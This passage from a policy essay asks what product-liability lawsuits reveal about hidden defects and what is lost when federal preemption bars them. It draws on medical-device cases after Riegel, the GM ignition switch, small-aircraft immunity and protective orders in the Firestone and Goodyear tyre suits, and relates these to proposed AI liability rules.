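Scalia defended the result partly by arguing that the FDA has better information than a jury. The agency's experts weigh the lives a device will save against the deaths it will cause. A jury "sees only the cost of a more dangerous design", because the patients who benefited are not in court. Elsewhere in the opinion, he mentioned a heart pump for children that the FDA had approved even though fewer than half the children using it survived. The parents of a child who died could tell a jury what went wrong with the pump, but no witness would represent the children it had saved. On this view, a verdict can mislead people about a device's safety even when the jury gets every fact about the injury right.

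Justice John Paul Stevens agreed that the wording of the statute barred the suit, but he called this reasoning the Court's own policy argument and saw no evidence that Congress had shared it. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the only dissenter, thought Congress had meant to stop states from running rival approval systems, not to end injury suits. She quoted Margaret Porter, a former chief counsel of the FDA, who wrote in 1997 that even the most thorough regulation "may fail to identify potential problems". Clinical studies follow a limited number of patients for a limited time, so some defects emerge only after years of ordinary use. Ginsburg also pointed out that new drugs go through a review at least as rigorous as the one for devices, and that courts had overwhelmingly allowed suits over drugs. A manufacturer could still show the jury the FDA's approval as evidence that it had been careful.

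For years the FDA treated its approval of a device as a minimum that state law could add to, but in 2004 its lawyers told an appeals court that approval "sets a ceiling as well as a floor". The Congressional Research Service's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.*, a 2012 briefing for Congress, describes the policy dispute. Opponents of barring lawsuits argued that discovery might expose what a company had withheld, and that outsiders cannot challenge what an application contains. Supporters replied that market pressure would make companies improve their devices without the threat of lawsuits.

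Federal oversight continues after approval. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries, dangerous malfunctions and new studies, and the FDA can withdraw its approval. The bar on lawsuits is hardest to defend when a manufacturer discovers a danger before the FDA does, or when the FDA has yet to act. The Legal Examiner, a legal news site critical of the ruling, pointed to a footnote in which Ginsburg wrote that the decision did not reach defects discovered only after approval. Lower courts have generally applied the bar to those defects anyway. Members of Congress introduced bills to reverse the ruling in 2009 and 2010, but they failed.

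### The suits that survived

*Riegel* still allowed what lawyers call parallel claims. A state may let people sue over conduct that breaks the FDA's rules, because the state's duty then matches the federal one and adds nothing to it. Suppose the FDA approved a pacemaker lead with a certain thickness of insulation, and the factory shipped leads with less. A patient hurt by a short circuit could sue for negligence, but not if the lead matched the approved specification, even if that specification turned out to be poor.

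An earlier decision, *Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001), narrows this opening. Patients with bone screws in their spines alleged that a consultant had obtained clearance for the screws by misleading the FDA about how surgeons would use them. The Supreme Court held that federal law barred the claim because punishing fraud on the FDA is the federal government's job. It also worried that companies afraid of such suits would send the agency masses of documents it neither wanted nor needed. After the two rulings, a patient suing over a PMA device must identify conduct that violated federal law, but the claim must rest on a state-law duty that would exist without the federal statute.

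This makes it harder for lawyers to find out what a company did. A plaintiff usually has to identify the broken federal requirement before discovery begins, but the detailed specifications in a PMA file are mostly confidential, so the lawyer may need the company's documents to write a complaint good enough to obtain them. *Buckman* also bars the claim that would let lawyers most directly investigate whether a company deceived its regulator.

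Some appeals courts have let patients sue manufacturers for failing to report known risks to the FDA. In *Stengel v. Medtronic* (2013), the Ninth Circuit allowed such a suit on the theory that Arizona law already required manufacturers to pass on these warnings. The Eleventh Circuit later rejected a similar claim. Where courts permit these suits, they give companies a reason to keep the FDA informed, which adds to what the agency knows while leaving it to judge safety.

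### What changed after 2008

The most detailed evidence comes from *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024), a working paper that an economics journal published in 2026. The paper tracks 45 leading device companies from 1995 to 2020, covering each company's FDA applications and the lawsuits against it in 2,089 product categories. It counts lawsuits in multidistrict litigation, in which federal courts send similar cases to one judge for discovery and other pretrial work. About 97% of the federal device suits filed in 2018 went through this procedure. The 215,483 suits in the sample were concentrated against 16 companies and in 28 product categories.

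Suits over PMA devices became less common after *Riegel*. Galasso and Luo compared these devices with high-risk 510(k) devices, those in the top tenth for reports of malfunctions and injuries. The yearly chance that a company faced litigation over a PMA product fell by about three percentage points relative to that group. Plaintiffs' lawyers tried to get around the ruling, for example by alleging faulty manufacture where they might once have alleged faulty design, but these suits did not fully replace the ones lost. Litigation therefore produced less discovery about PMA devices than it would have without the ruling. We can't tell from the drop in suits how much of the missing evidence would have been new.

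Litigation also affected which products companies brought to market. While a company was being sued, typically for about seven years, it was about 40% less likely to file for a new product in the category at issue. Filings recovered from around the second year after the litigation ended. Competitors in the same category also filed less, though the effect was smaller. Filings in other categories did not fall, and the companies' patenting did not slow. For PMA devices, the link between suits and fewer new products disappeared after *Riegel*, perhaps because the surviving suits concerned manufacturing faults more than design.

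Galasso and Luo suspect that companies delay redesigns because a plaintiff's lawyer could use a new design as evidence that the old one was defective. If so, lawsuits can reveal knowledge but also delay its use, since a company may know how to make a safer device and wait years to sell it. However, the 40% figure is an estimate of an association. When Galasso and Luo checked it using the *Riegel* ruling as a natural experiment, they found an effect in the same direction but implausibly large. Taken literally, it meant that litigation lowered the probability of a filing by more than 100 percentage points.

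The findings on safety favour lawsuits. Devices introduced during litigation drew fewer adverse event reports than devices introduced before it, and the reports were less severe. The share of reports involving injury or death was 21 percentage points lower for devices introduced during litigation and 47 points lower for those introduced afterwards. Defendants also filed more safety-related patents during the suits.

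These figures are suggestive at best, because Galasso and Luo did not know how many patients used each device. Fewer reports could mean fewer patients. The share of serious reports could fall because doctors stopped using a type of device that had drawn many lawsuits on their sickest patients. More importantly, Galasso and Luo compared products introduced before, during and after litigation, and did not measure whether *Riegel* itself made PMA devices safer or more dangerous.

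Immunity could also lead companies to give regulators more evidence. PMA requires clinical data that 510(k) usually doesn't, and since *Riegel* in 2008 it has also protected manufacturers from most suits. *Responses to Liability Immunization* (Gentry and McMichael, 2020) found that after *Riegel*, approvals in high-risk product categories rose relative to those in low-risk ones, which suggests that companies take this protection into account.

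How this affected knowledge depends on what the companies would have done otherwise. If they would have sent the same devices through 510(k), the FDA gained evidence it would never have seen, which might well outweigh the loss of some lawsuits. If they would have kept such risky devices off the market, the ruling exposed more patients to danger but also produced more evidence. Patients who cannot sue the manufacturer may sue their doctors instead, but those suits are more likely to reveal the hospital's records than the company's test results.

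### The reports that nobody could see

The worked example of a hidden defect depended on whether plaintiffs' lawyers look for dangers independently of the agency. Galasso and Luo were able to test this using an FDA reporting programme that few people knew about.

The FDA normally puts adverse event reports in a public database. By the 1990s, thousands were arriving each month and about 15 staff were reviewing them. To save time, the agency let makers of certain devices send quarterly summaries, and from 1999 it stored these separately without publishing them. It later said their format did not fit the public database. Christina Jewett, a reporter at Kaiser Health News, exposed the programme in March 2019, and a former FDA commissioner told her he had known nothing about it. By the time the programme ended that June, it had collected 5.8 million reports on 102 types of device. The public database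 received 8.2 million over the same period.

Galasso and Luo found that an extra thousand public FDA reports about a company's products in one category went with a rise of about 0.4 percentage points in the yearly chance of litigation. That is a large increase, because the average chance across the whole sample was also 0.4%. An extra thousand hidden reports made no difference. This suggests that lawyers didn't learn of defects mainly from patients and doctors, because then more injuries should have led to more suits whether or not the FDA published the reports.

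Part of the gap may reflect which events stayed hidden. The FDA meant the programme for problems it already knew well and excluded reports of deaths. Galasso and Luo partly addressed this by leaving out the 12 device types the FDA had invited first, whose problems were probably the most familiar, and the result held.

The finding suggests that mass lawsuits over devices mostly follow warnings that are already public. Plaintiffs' lawyers search the FDA's database for clusters of injuries and then advertise for clients. Because these suits depend on published reports, an agency can weaken litigation without preemption by withholding them. But publication also gives companies a reason to send fewer reports if they expect them to attract lawyers. To weaken that incentive, federal law generally keeps mandatory reports out of evidence in civil suits.

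Most known defects never lead to mass litigation. Galasso and Luo counted one company's products in one category in one year as a single observation. Between 2003 and 2020, companies recalled products for moderate or serious risks in about 4% of observations. Active litigation occurred in only 0.4% of observations over the study's full period. Companies begin most recalls voluntarily, though some may do so partly because they fear being sued.

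### Who found the defects?

Four well-known failures give a better idea of who noticed a particular defect and what a suit added afterwards, which these averages can't show. Patients could sue freely over metal-on-metal hips and pelvic mesh, which reached the market through 510(k). Sprint Fidelis heart leads and the Essure contraceptive had premarket approval, so the bar applied to most suits over them.

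DePuy, a Johnson & Johnson company, began selling its ASR total hip implant in the United States in 2005. The ball and socket were both metal, and in some patients they shed particles that damaged the surrounding tissue. From 2007, Australia's national registry of joint replacements reported that versions of the implant were failing unusually often. DePuy recalled the implant worldwide in August 2010, after registry data from England and Wales showed that about one patient in eight needed another operation within five years.

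Most of the American suits came after the recall, but they produced evidence that no registry could have. Court records disclosed for a 2013 trial in Los Angeles included an unpublished internal analysis from 2011, in which the company estimated that nearly 40% of the hips would fail within five years.

The FDA's warning about pelvic mesh also came before most of the lawsuits. Surgeons implanted this plastic netting through the vagina to support organs that had slipped out of place. The FDA cleared the first product for that use in 2002. In October 2008 the agency warned doctors that it had received more than 1,000 reports of complications from mesh over three years. In 2011 it added that serious complications were not rare.

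Women eventually filed more than 100,000 suits over the mesh. At a federal trial in West Virginia in 2013, jurors saw a safety data sheet for a plastic that the defendant, C. R. Bard, had used in its mesh. In it, the plastic's supplier warned against implanting the material permanently in the human body. A surgeon could not have discovered this warning by examining patients. But the suits didn't end sales quickly, and the FDA waited until 2019 to order the remaining manufacturers to stop selling mesh for vaginal repair of prolapse.

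In 2004 Medtronic began selling Sprint Fidelis, a thin wire that connected an implanted defibrillator to the heart. By early 2007 Robert Hauser, a cardiologist in Minneapolis, had noticed the wires fracturing in patients at his hospital, and he found more cases in the FDA's public database. A fractured wire could give a patient repeated, painful shocks or fail to deliver a shock the patient needed. Medtronic stopped selling the wire in October 2007, after doctors had implanted about 268,000 worldwide.

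The Court decided *Riegel* four months later, so the ruling cannot have delayed the discovery. But it led a federal judge to dismiss the consolidated suits in January 2009, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2010. Medtronic agreed to pay $268 million to settle the claims, but there was no federal trial to establish when its engineers had first understood the problem.

Essure's problems took longer to emerge. The FDA approved the device, a small metal coil placed in the fallopian tubes as permanent contraception, in 2002. Women with pain, bleeding or displaced coils began comparing their experiences in a Facebook group in 2011, and many reported their injuries to the FDA. The agency called a meeting of outside experts in September 2015. A month later, researchers using New York State records reported in the *BMJ* that women with Essure were about ten times as likely to need another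 operation within a year as women sterilised by conventional keyhole surgery.

The FDA required a prominent warning in 2016, and Bayer, by then the manufacturer, stopped selling the device in the United States in 2018. Despite *Riegel*, some judges let narrow claims proceed, including claims that the manufacturer had not passed injury reports on to the FDA. In 2020, Bayer agreed to pay about $1.6 billion to settle most of the roughly 39,000 claims.

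None of the four dangers first became public through a lawsuit. The dangers of the metal hip and the heart wire emerged within about three years of the devices going on sale, although patients could sue freely over only one of them. Those of mesh and Essure took much longer. Doctors could fairly easily recognise a broken wire or count repeat hip operations, whereas chronic pain has many possible causes. This difference probably mattered more than whether patients could sue. Four famous cases can't settle the question, though, and they necessarily leave out devices whose defects are still unknown.

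The lawsuits over hips and mesh added evidence of what the companies knew, and the bar on lawsuits removed much of the chance to get such evidence about Sprint Fidelis. That loss matters to regulators, who need to know when a company's private estimates are far worse than its public ones. The bar seems to have done less to hinder detection of the defects themselves, because doctors, patients and registries were already noticing injuries and could make them public. Lawsuits would matter more for a product whose failures nobody else could see.

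## What did lawsuits reveal about vehicles, and what was lost where they were barred?

Car manufacturers have no general protection from injury suits. In 2013 one such suit helped explain a fatal defect that General Motors (GM) had been investigating for years and that federal regulators had missed. By contrast, Congress ended most suits over older small aircraft in 1994. Judges have also blocked some car suits that the federal statute appeared to protect, and those rulings are the most important part of this history for interpreting the AI bills.

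### A savings clause that did not save every suit

Under the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), part of the Department of Transportation, sets minimum safety standards for new vehicles. Manufacturers certify that their own cars comply, without the pre-sale approval that the FDA requires for the riskiest medical devices. Where a federal standard exists, any state standard for the same aspect of performance must be identical. But under the Act's savings clause, compliance "does not exempt a person from liability at common law". A jury can therefore find that a roof is too weak even if it meets the federal standard, although the state's legislature can't require manufacturers to build a stronger one.

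The clause did not help Alexis Geier, whose 1987 Honda Accord had seat belts but no driver's airbag. In *Geier v. American Honda*, the Supreme Court barred her suit by five votes to four because it conflicted with the department's plans. The Court described those plans in a later case about seat belts, *Williamson v. Mazda Motor of America, Inc.* (2011). In 1984 the department had told manufacturers to start fitting restraints that protect people who don't buckle up, beginning with 10% of new cars. It let them choose between airbags and automatic belts. Drivers had disliked an earlier device that stopped a car from starting until they fastened their belts, and the department feared a similar backlash if it required airbags everywhere. Airbags could also injure children sitting out of position, and some owners might not pay to replace an airbag after it deployed. The department also hoped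 that a mix of systems would show how well each one worked.

That last reason complicates the case against preemption. The department wanted to compare belts with airbags, and it would have had fewer belts to study if juries had punished every manufacturer that chose them. Blocking a suit can therefore protect a source of knowledge. Geier's lawyer thought the plan needed lawsuits, and told the U.S. Supreme Court at oral argument that Elizabeth Dole, the transportation secretary in 1984, had relied on "potential liability for deficient systems" to stop manufacturers from all choosing the cheaper belts. Federal law already required airbags in all new cars when the Court ruled in 2000, so the ruling came too late to protect the comparison.

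Manufacturers soon raised the same defence in other suits. *The Truth about Torts* (Funk, McGarity and colleagues, 2008), a white paper by law professors opposed to preemption, describes how courts divided. In *Griffith v. General Motors*, the Eleventh Circuit barred a suit over a pickup truck that had only a lap belt in the front middle seat, because the federal standard permitted that design. In *O'Hara v. General Motors*, the Fifth Circuit allowed a suit over window glass because it read the glass standard as only a minimum.

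The Supreme Court narrowed the defence in *Williamson*. In 2002 another vehicle hit the Williamson family's Mazda minivan head on. Delbert and Alexa Williamson, who were wearing lap-and-shoulder belts, survived, but Thanh Williamson, who had only a lap belt in a rear aisle seat, died. California's courts dismissed the family's suit on the pleadings, so it ended before discovery. All eight participating justices voted to revive it. The department had again let manufacturers choose, but mainly because it thought lap-and-shoulder belts would cost too much in those seats, and it had no interest in a mix of belts. The Court held that giving manufacturers a choice blocks a suit only if preserving that choice was a significant aim of the regulation. Justice Clarence Thomas agreed with the result but called this inquiry "psychoanalysis" of the regulators. He would have applied the savings clause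 as written.

Between 2000 and 2011, judges dismissed some suits that the law allowed. The public probably lost little information from this, because anyone could see that a seat had no shoulder belt, and the department had already studied the question. At most, discovery might have shown what manufacturers' engineers knew about lap-belt injuries.

### When the regulator claimed preemption itself

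In 2005 NHTSA began to assert preemption in the preambles to its proposed rules, the explanatory text that comes before the rule. Funk and colleagues counted three such proposals, on roof strength, truck mirrors and the definition of a seating position. A preamble is not law, but the Supreme Court had given weight in *Geier* to the regulator's account of its own aims, so a preamble could help a manufacturer defeat a suit years later.

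The roof proposal rested on NHTSA's prediction that if juries demanded very strong roofs, manufacturers would add weight high up in the vehicle, making it more likely to roll over. Manufacturers agreed. Consumer groups, trial lawyers and 27 state attorneys general objected, and some critics pointed out that manufacturers could use lighter, stronger steel.

NHTSA then tested more vehicles, including old and new versions of the Toyota Camry, Toyota Tacoma and Honda Accord, all of which had much stronger roofs after a redesign. By the agency's measure of stability, none of the three had become more likely to roll over. In its final rule in the Federal Register (2009), NHTSA withdrew the preemption claim. It could not identify any roof strength above which it expected the overall safety benefit to shrink.

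If judges had accepted the 2005 preamble, they would have blocked suits because of a danger that the agency later failed to find. Yet NHTSA corrected the mistake through public comments and its own tests, without a verdict, which supports the view that agencies can learn on their own. A new administration had also taken office in January 2009, so the tests may not explain the whole reversal. NHTSA took the narrower view again in 2025, when it proposed to retire an obsolete roof standard and said it did not intend to preempt suits that would impose a higher standard, according to PolicyRisk's *Federal Regulators Propose Stronger Roof-Crush Tests for Future Vehicles*.

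An AI law with a savings clause could still lead to the same dispute if a regulator later adopted a standard whose purpose a suit would obstruct. For example, a federal agency might let developers choose among several methods of stopping a model from helping to make weapons. If the agency said it wanted variety so it could compare the methods, a claim that a developer should have used a particular one would resemble Geier's. If it allowed the choice only because the best method was expensive, the claim would resemble the Williamsons' and could probably proceed. Nobody yet knows which safeguards work best, so an agency could truthfully say it wanted variety.

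Congress could reduce this risk by stating that compliance with a federal AI standard never blocks a common-law claim, even if the claim would obstruct the standard's purpose. The 1966 Act did not explicitly address that conflict, so the Court resolved it.

### Six years with the answer on file

The GM case raised no such conflict, because no federal standard set the force needed to turn an ignition key. In 2002 Raymond DeGiorgio, a GM engineer, approved a switch that turned too easily. If a driver's knee brushed the key, the switch could slip from "run" to "accessory", which stalled the engine and disabled the airbags.

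MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* reports that drivers of the Saturn Ion, the first car with the switch, complained of stalling almost immediately, as did drivers of the Chevrolet Cobalt, which went on sale in 2004. GM's engineers knew about the stalls but treated them as a customer satisfaction issue, because they thought a driver could still steer to the side of the road. They did not realise that the airbags would fail if a stalled car crashed.

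In 2006 a Cobalt crashed in Wisconsin, killing two teenage girls. Keith Young, a state trooper, found the ignition switch in the accessory position and saw that the airbags had not inflated. He then found five complaints to federal regulators about Cobalts that had stalled, and a bulletin in which GM had told its dealers about the problem. Young concluded that the switch had slipped before the crash and disabled the airbags. A team from Indiana University, which investigated the same crash in 2007, also linked the switch to the airbag failure.

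GM had an electronic copy of Young's report in 2007, but none of the engineers investigating the switch reported seeing it until 2014. GM also sent the report to NHTSA in June 2007, where two staff members reviewed it without noting the link. Later that year an NHTSA official proposed a formal investigation of airbag failures in Cobalts and Ions, but an agency panel decided that the data showed no clear trend. Staff of the House Energy and Commerce Committee later concluded that NHTSA had ample information by then to identify a possible defect. The agency had commissioned three separate investigations of Cobalt crashes without noticing what they had in common.

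The U.S. Department of Transportation at first defended NHTSA's work, telling Congress in 2014 that the agency had examined the available information several times. A year later NHTSA accepted part of the blame. It admitted that its staff lacked the technical knowledge to connect the switch with the airbags and had not pressed GM when the company gave incomplete answers about fatal crashes (Los Angeles Times, 2015). The agency also acknowledged that it had "discounted or not fully investigated" other people's findings, according to IndustryWeek's *US Auto Regulator Admits Failures in GM Ignition Switch Case*.

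John Sprague, a GM engineer who worked with the company's liability defence team, began tracking the airbag failures in 2007. He suspected the ignition, and because the failures stopped after the 2007 model year, he wondered whether someone had changed the switch. DeGiorgio had approved a stiffer version in April 2006 but kept the old part number, in breach of GM's procedures. When colleagues asked in 2009, he said the switch had not changed, which made it an unlikely explanation for why only the older cars failed. He has since said under oath that he does not remember authorising the change, as Fortune (2014) reported.

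### What the Meltons' expert found

Brooke Melton, a nurse in Georgia, died in March 2010 when her 2005 Cobalt slid on a wet road and hit another car. The police thought she had been driving too fast. Her parents knew that the car had stalled a few days earlier, and in 2011 they sued GM. Their lawyer, Lance Cooper, hired an engineer, Mark Hood, who X-rayed and took apart her ignition switch and a newer one with the same part number to compare them. The spring and plunger in the newer switch were longer by a combined 1.6 millimetres or so, which made the key harder to turn by accident.

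GM's outside lawyers called the finding a "bombshell". Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor whom GM hired to investigate the delay, interviewed more than 230 witnesses. In his testimony to a Senate subcommittee, *Examining Accountability and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls*, Valukas (2014) said that GM's staff did not understand that the switch had changed until the plaintiff's expert compared the two versions. The Center for Auto Safety (2014), a consumer group, called the Valukas report a corporate defence against criminal charges and said it ignored early-warning reports of deaths and injuries dating back to 2004. But this account of the expert's role embarrasses GM, so an investigator who favoured the company would have had little reason to invent it.

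GM still took another ten months to begin the recall, in February 2014. By the end of that year, it had recalled 2.6 million cars with the switches. A plaintiff's lawyer again gave NHTSA information it lacked, according to *Response to NHTSA's "Path Forward"*, a critique of the agency by the consultancy Safety Research & Strategies. The lawyer asked NHTSA to investigate whether GM had acted in time, and told it that the first recall had left out some of the affected cars.

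GM initially acknowledged 13 deaths. A compensation fund that it paid for had accepted 124 death claims by the time it finished in 2015. Part of the difference comes from the fund's rules. Kenneth Feinberg, the lawyer who ran the fund, told the same Senate hearing (Senate Commerce Committee, 2015) that he would ignore whether a driver had been drunk, speeding or texting. He would ask only whether the switch was the proximate cause of the accident, meaning a direct enough cause for the law to recognise. The figure counts accepted claims, and some families may never have applied.

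### What would have happened without the suit?

Young had explained the danger in writing years before the Meltons' suit. The suit showed that the part had changed, which removed GM's main reason for doubting that explanation. According to the Valukas report, it was "highly likely" that GM would have finished its investigation much sooner if others had known about the change (Automotive News Europe, 2014).

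GM could have learned this without a lawsuit. Delphi, the company that made the switch, knew when the design had changed. But Insurance Journal (2014) reported that Delphi's e-mails about it reached GM's investigator only in the last phase of a two-and-a-half-year inquiry. Engineers at GM or NHTSA could also have bought two switches and opened them. Hood did not need a court order to X-ray a car part, but the suit gave him a reason to look. Discovery then let the family's lawyer question DeGiorgio under oath and find out how much GM had known about the stalling.

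We can't know how long the truth would have taken to emerge without the Meltons' suit, but GM's inquiry had made little progress by 2013, so the suit may well have saved many months. Removing all the Cobalt suits would probably have made a bigger difference than removing only the Meltons'. Sprague found the pattern while working for GM's defence team, and GM's lawyers sought another investigation in 2011 as they faced potentially costly verdicts. Without any suits, GM might never have opened the inquiry that Hood's discovery moved forward.

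The Cobalt case differed from most mass litigation over medical devices, in which lawyers followed public warnings. The Meltons sued more than two years before the recall, and Hood found something that neither the company's investigators nor the regulator had understood. The case is a good example of the independent search that makes lawsuits valuable in the earlier calculation about a hidden defect.

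Federal vehicle law would not have preempted the suit, because the 1966 Act leaves common-law claims outside its preemption clause and a verdict about the switch would not have obstructed any federal plan. The looser wording of the 2025 AI moratorium would have given a defendant more grounds to argue that the suit was preempted.

A rule like the one for PMA medical devices would have seriously hindered the family's lawsuit. If a federal agency had approved the Cobalt's design in advance, the family could not have argued that the design was unsafe. They might still have brought a parallel claim that GM had departed from the approved design, since the switch fell far below the company's own specification. But they would probably have had to identify the departure before discovery.

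The date of the crash mattered too. GM went through bankruptcy in 2009, and the new company initially took on claims only for crashes after July of that year. Melton died eight months later. If she had crashed in early 2009, any claim would have been against what remained of the old company, and her parents would have had much less reason to pay for an expert.

### When Congress ended suits over old aircraft

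The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 (GARA) is a much clearer case of preemption. It overrides state laws that would let people sue the manufacturer of a small aircraft more than 18 years after the aircraft's first delivery. The Act covers aircraft with fewer than 20 seats that don't carry passengers on scheduled flights. A new part has its own 18-year period, which starts when it is installed.

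Aircraft manufacturers had argued that lawsuits were destroying the industry. Annual sales of general aviation aircraft, which include most private planes, had fallen from about 18,000 in 1978 to 928 in 1994. Thousands of planes from the 1930s and 1940s were still flying, and their makers could be sued over any of them. After Congress restricted such suits, Cessna's general counsel estimated that new suits had fallen to less than half their earlier rate, and the company began making small piston aircraft again.

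Helland and Tabarrok (2008), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, used GARA to study what happens when people lose the right to sue. Moral hazard means taking less care because someone else will bear part of the loss. It is usually hard to measure in product liability because a change in the law affects manufacturers as well as customers. GARA largely avoids this problem because the manufacturer had settled the design of an 18-year-old plane long before the owner lost the right to sue. Any sudden change in accidents at that age therefore probably came from owners and pilots.

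The two economists drew a sample of 20,000 aircraft from federal registration records for 1982 to 2003 and matched them to accident reports. They compared how accident risk changed after 1994 for planes over 18 years old and for younger planes, adjusting for age, model, year of manufacture and type of use. The yearly probability of an accident fell by about 11% for the planes that had lost coverage. Before the law, roughly 74 in every 10,000 planes had an accident each year, so an 11% drop means about eight fewer.

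They again found a fall of about 11% when they looked only at planes that turned 18 after GARA had passed. The effect disappeared when they reran the analysis as if Congress had passed the law in 1987, which suggests that the result does not simply reflect something about older planes. Comparing planes aged 17 and 19 showed a fall of about 15%, but this was not statistically significant. The published version put the main effect at 13.6%, according to Tabarrok's 2013 Marginal Revolution blog post, *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard*.

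Part of the improvement came from flying less. Owners retired old planes sooner, and night flying fell sharply from an already low level. Pilots also became more likely to wear seat belts and file flight plans. People who lose the right to sue may therefore take more care, which is a reason to limit liability when they control much of the risk. Pedestrians don't have the kind of control over a driverless car that pilots have when they decide whether to fly at night.

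The study provides almost no evidence about lost knowledge. It compares planes whose designs were already fixed, so it can't show whether manufacturers investigated fewer accidents or discovered defects later. The loss may have been small in any case. Many of an aircraft model's faults have already appeared by the time it has flown for 18 years, though metal fatigue and corrosion can take longer. Federal investigators also routinely examine civil aircraft accidents, while most fatal car crashes receive no comparable federal inquiry. Researchers could measure any loss of knowledge by checking whether the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) took longer to order repairs to older models after 1994.

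Congress still allowed suits against manufacturers that knowingly misled the FAA or concealed information from it, according to AVweb's *GARA*, a guide to the law for pilots and owners. The plaintiff must set out specific facts about the deception in the complaint. *Buckman* largely closed off this type of claim for medical devices.

### The suits that nobody hears about

The Cobalt case is famous because the expert found something. Suits in which the experts find nothing rarely lead to Senate hearings, and the same selection affects other well-known cases, such as those over Firestone tyres and Toyota's sudden acceleration. Even the Cobalt record contains many failures, as GM had dealt with claims over Cobalt crashes for years before Hood compared the switches. Senator Claire McCaskill, who chaired the 2014 hearing, accused GM's lawyers of playing "whack-a-mole" with individual suits to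 limit the company's liability. The case shows that a lawsuit can uncover what a regulator has missed, but not how often this happens.

Suits that courts barred are even harder to assess. Early dismissals leave no company documents to examine, and lawyers turn away many other clients without filing. *Williamson* may partly solve this problem, because it reopened a type of claim that several courts had been dismissing. Researchers could check whether discovery in the seat-belt suits that went ahead after 2011 produced anything that NHTSA did not already have.

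## Do lawsuits hide or distort what they find?

Brooke Melton's parents wanted to warn other Cobalt drivers about what their lawsuit had uncovered, but a protective order required them to keep the evidence confidential. Both sides had agreed to the order, and a Georgia judge had approved it in December 2011. *Secrecy by Stipulation* (Engstrom, Engstrom and colleagues, 2024), a study of such orders, reports that more drivers died while the family had to stay silent. A former chief counsel of NHTSA said the agency could have acted sooner with the evidence.

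A lawsuit can therefore uncover a real danger without the people at risk learning of it. A suit can also spread a false alarm if a jury blames a product for an illness the product did not cause. The more often either happens, the less the public loses when Congress bars suits.

### What Firestone's opponents knew

In the early 1990s people began suing Firestone after the tread peeled off their tyres at speed and their vehicles, mostly Ford Explorers, crashed or rolled over. *Rearranging Deck Chairs on the Titanic*, a 2002 law review article by McCallum, reports that several of their lawyers had recognised a pattern by 1996 but repeatedly decided not to tell NHTSA. The agency had recently closed several investigations of tyres and sport utility vehicles without finding a defect, and judges had then dismissed many suits. The lawyers feared that if NHTSA investigated Firestone's tyres and found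 no defect, it would ruin their clients' cases.

The lawyers broke no rule by keeping quiet, because ethics rules in nearly every state barred them from revealing information that could damage a client's case unless the client agreed. They could have asked their clients for permission. Meanwhile, they shared documents with each other through the Attorneys Information Exchange Group, which had about 600 plaintiffs' lawyers as members and had collected 400,000 pages on Ford and Firestone by the time Congress held hearings. Members often negotiated protective orders that let them pass documents to other plaintiffs' lawyers, but regulators never saw much of this material.

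Firestone also wanted secrecy. Kim Van Etten's son died in 1997 when a tyre lost its tread, and she settled with Firestone and Ford about a year and a half after suing. CBS News' *Hush Money?* reports that a judge later unsealed a document from her case at the request of news organisations. It showed that in 1992 customers had returned more than 1,400 tyres from a single factory because the belts inside had separated or appeared to have separated.

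The story came out when a lawyer told a reporter at KHOU, a Houston television station, about a case involving "tread separation" and said there might be others (Poynter, 2002). After the station's report in February 2000, complaints to NHTSA rose sharply. The agency opened a formal investigation in May, and on 9 August Firestone recalled 14.4 million tyres, of which about 6.5 million were still in use. NHTSA eventually linked 271 deaths to Firestone tyres.

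The regulator, NHTSA, might not have acted even if the lawyers had warned it in 1996, so their silence did not necessarily delay action by four years. Strategic Safety (2001), a consultancy that had investigated the tyres, said it had identified only about 30 cases by 1998, all from public lawsuits and complaints. The firm was defending its own conduct, but NHTSA's records partly support its account. In July 1998, the insurer State Farm told the agency about 21 claims. According to *Firestone Tire Recall*, a briefing for Congress (Rothberg, Bass and Thompson, 2001), NHTSA recorded 46 reports between 1991 and 1999 about a group of some 47 million tyres, and thought this too few to justify an investigation. The lawyers' files might have persuaded it to investigate, because they covered more crashes and contained the tyre maker's own data.

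Once those data became public, researchers learned things from them that nobody had set out to prove in court. Krueger and Mas (2002), in *Strikes, Scabs and Tread Separations*, used records that the recall, hearings and lawsuits had brought out. Laboratory tests by Ford and Firestone had found no single defect that explained the failures. Krueger and Mas found that tyres from the factory in Decatur, Illinois, failed more often when made during a bitter labour dispute between 1994 and 1996. The same pattern appeared in injury claims, complaints to NHTSA and Firestone's engineering tests.

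### Twenty years of sealed claims

Goodyear kept the problems with its G159 tyre from the regulator for much longer. It introduced the tyre in 1996 for delivery vans, which make short trips at low speeds, but large motorhomes that spent hours on fast roads also used it. In a letter asking for a recall, NHTSA (2022) wrote that one size failed far more often than other G159 tyres. The agency believed Goodyear had concluded by January 2002 that, under the company's own specifications, the tyre did not suit large motorhomes. Goodyear received claims for eight deaths between 2002 and 2009.

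Little of this reached the agency. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2022), the summary that closed the investigation, lists ten consumer complaints and nine claims reported by Goodyear, involving one death and 13 injuries. The reporting rules did not cover many of the other claims, and protective orders and confidential settlements prevented the claimants from sending the evidence to NHTSA themselves.

The secrecy also hurt other plaintiffs. The Haeger family settled with Goodyear in 2010 after their motorhome crashed. Their lawyer, David Kurtz, then read in a newspaper that Goodyear had produced heat tests in another G159 suit, although it had never given them to him. In a later Arizona case, a judge allowed Goodyear's records to go to NHTSA, which opened its investigation in December 2017. Public Justice, the legal group that had asked for the records, reports in *Haeger v. Goodyear* that the judge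 also unsealed records for the public in April 2018, writing that Goodyear's interest in confidentiality "does not come close to outweighing the public's need for access".

Goodyear denied that the tyre was defective and blamed owners for overloading and underinflating it. It also said protective orders were appropriate in some cases. Goodyear recalled 173,237 of the tyres in June 2022, after NHTSA had threatened a public hearing and court action, according to the outdoor news site GearJunkie. It had stopped making them in 2003, so few can still have been on the road. Secrecy explains only part of the delay, because NHTSA took more than four years to request a recall after seeing the records.

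### How often judges approve secrecy

People who obtain documents in discovery may normally share them. A federal judge can forbid this with a protective order, but only for "good cause" under Rule 26(c) of the federal court rules. Many orders cover a whole case and let each side decide which of its own documents to mark confidential. The public has a stronger right to see documents that a party files with the court to support an argument, because those documents may influence the judge's decision.

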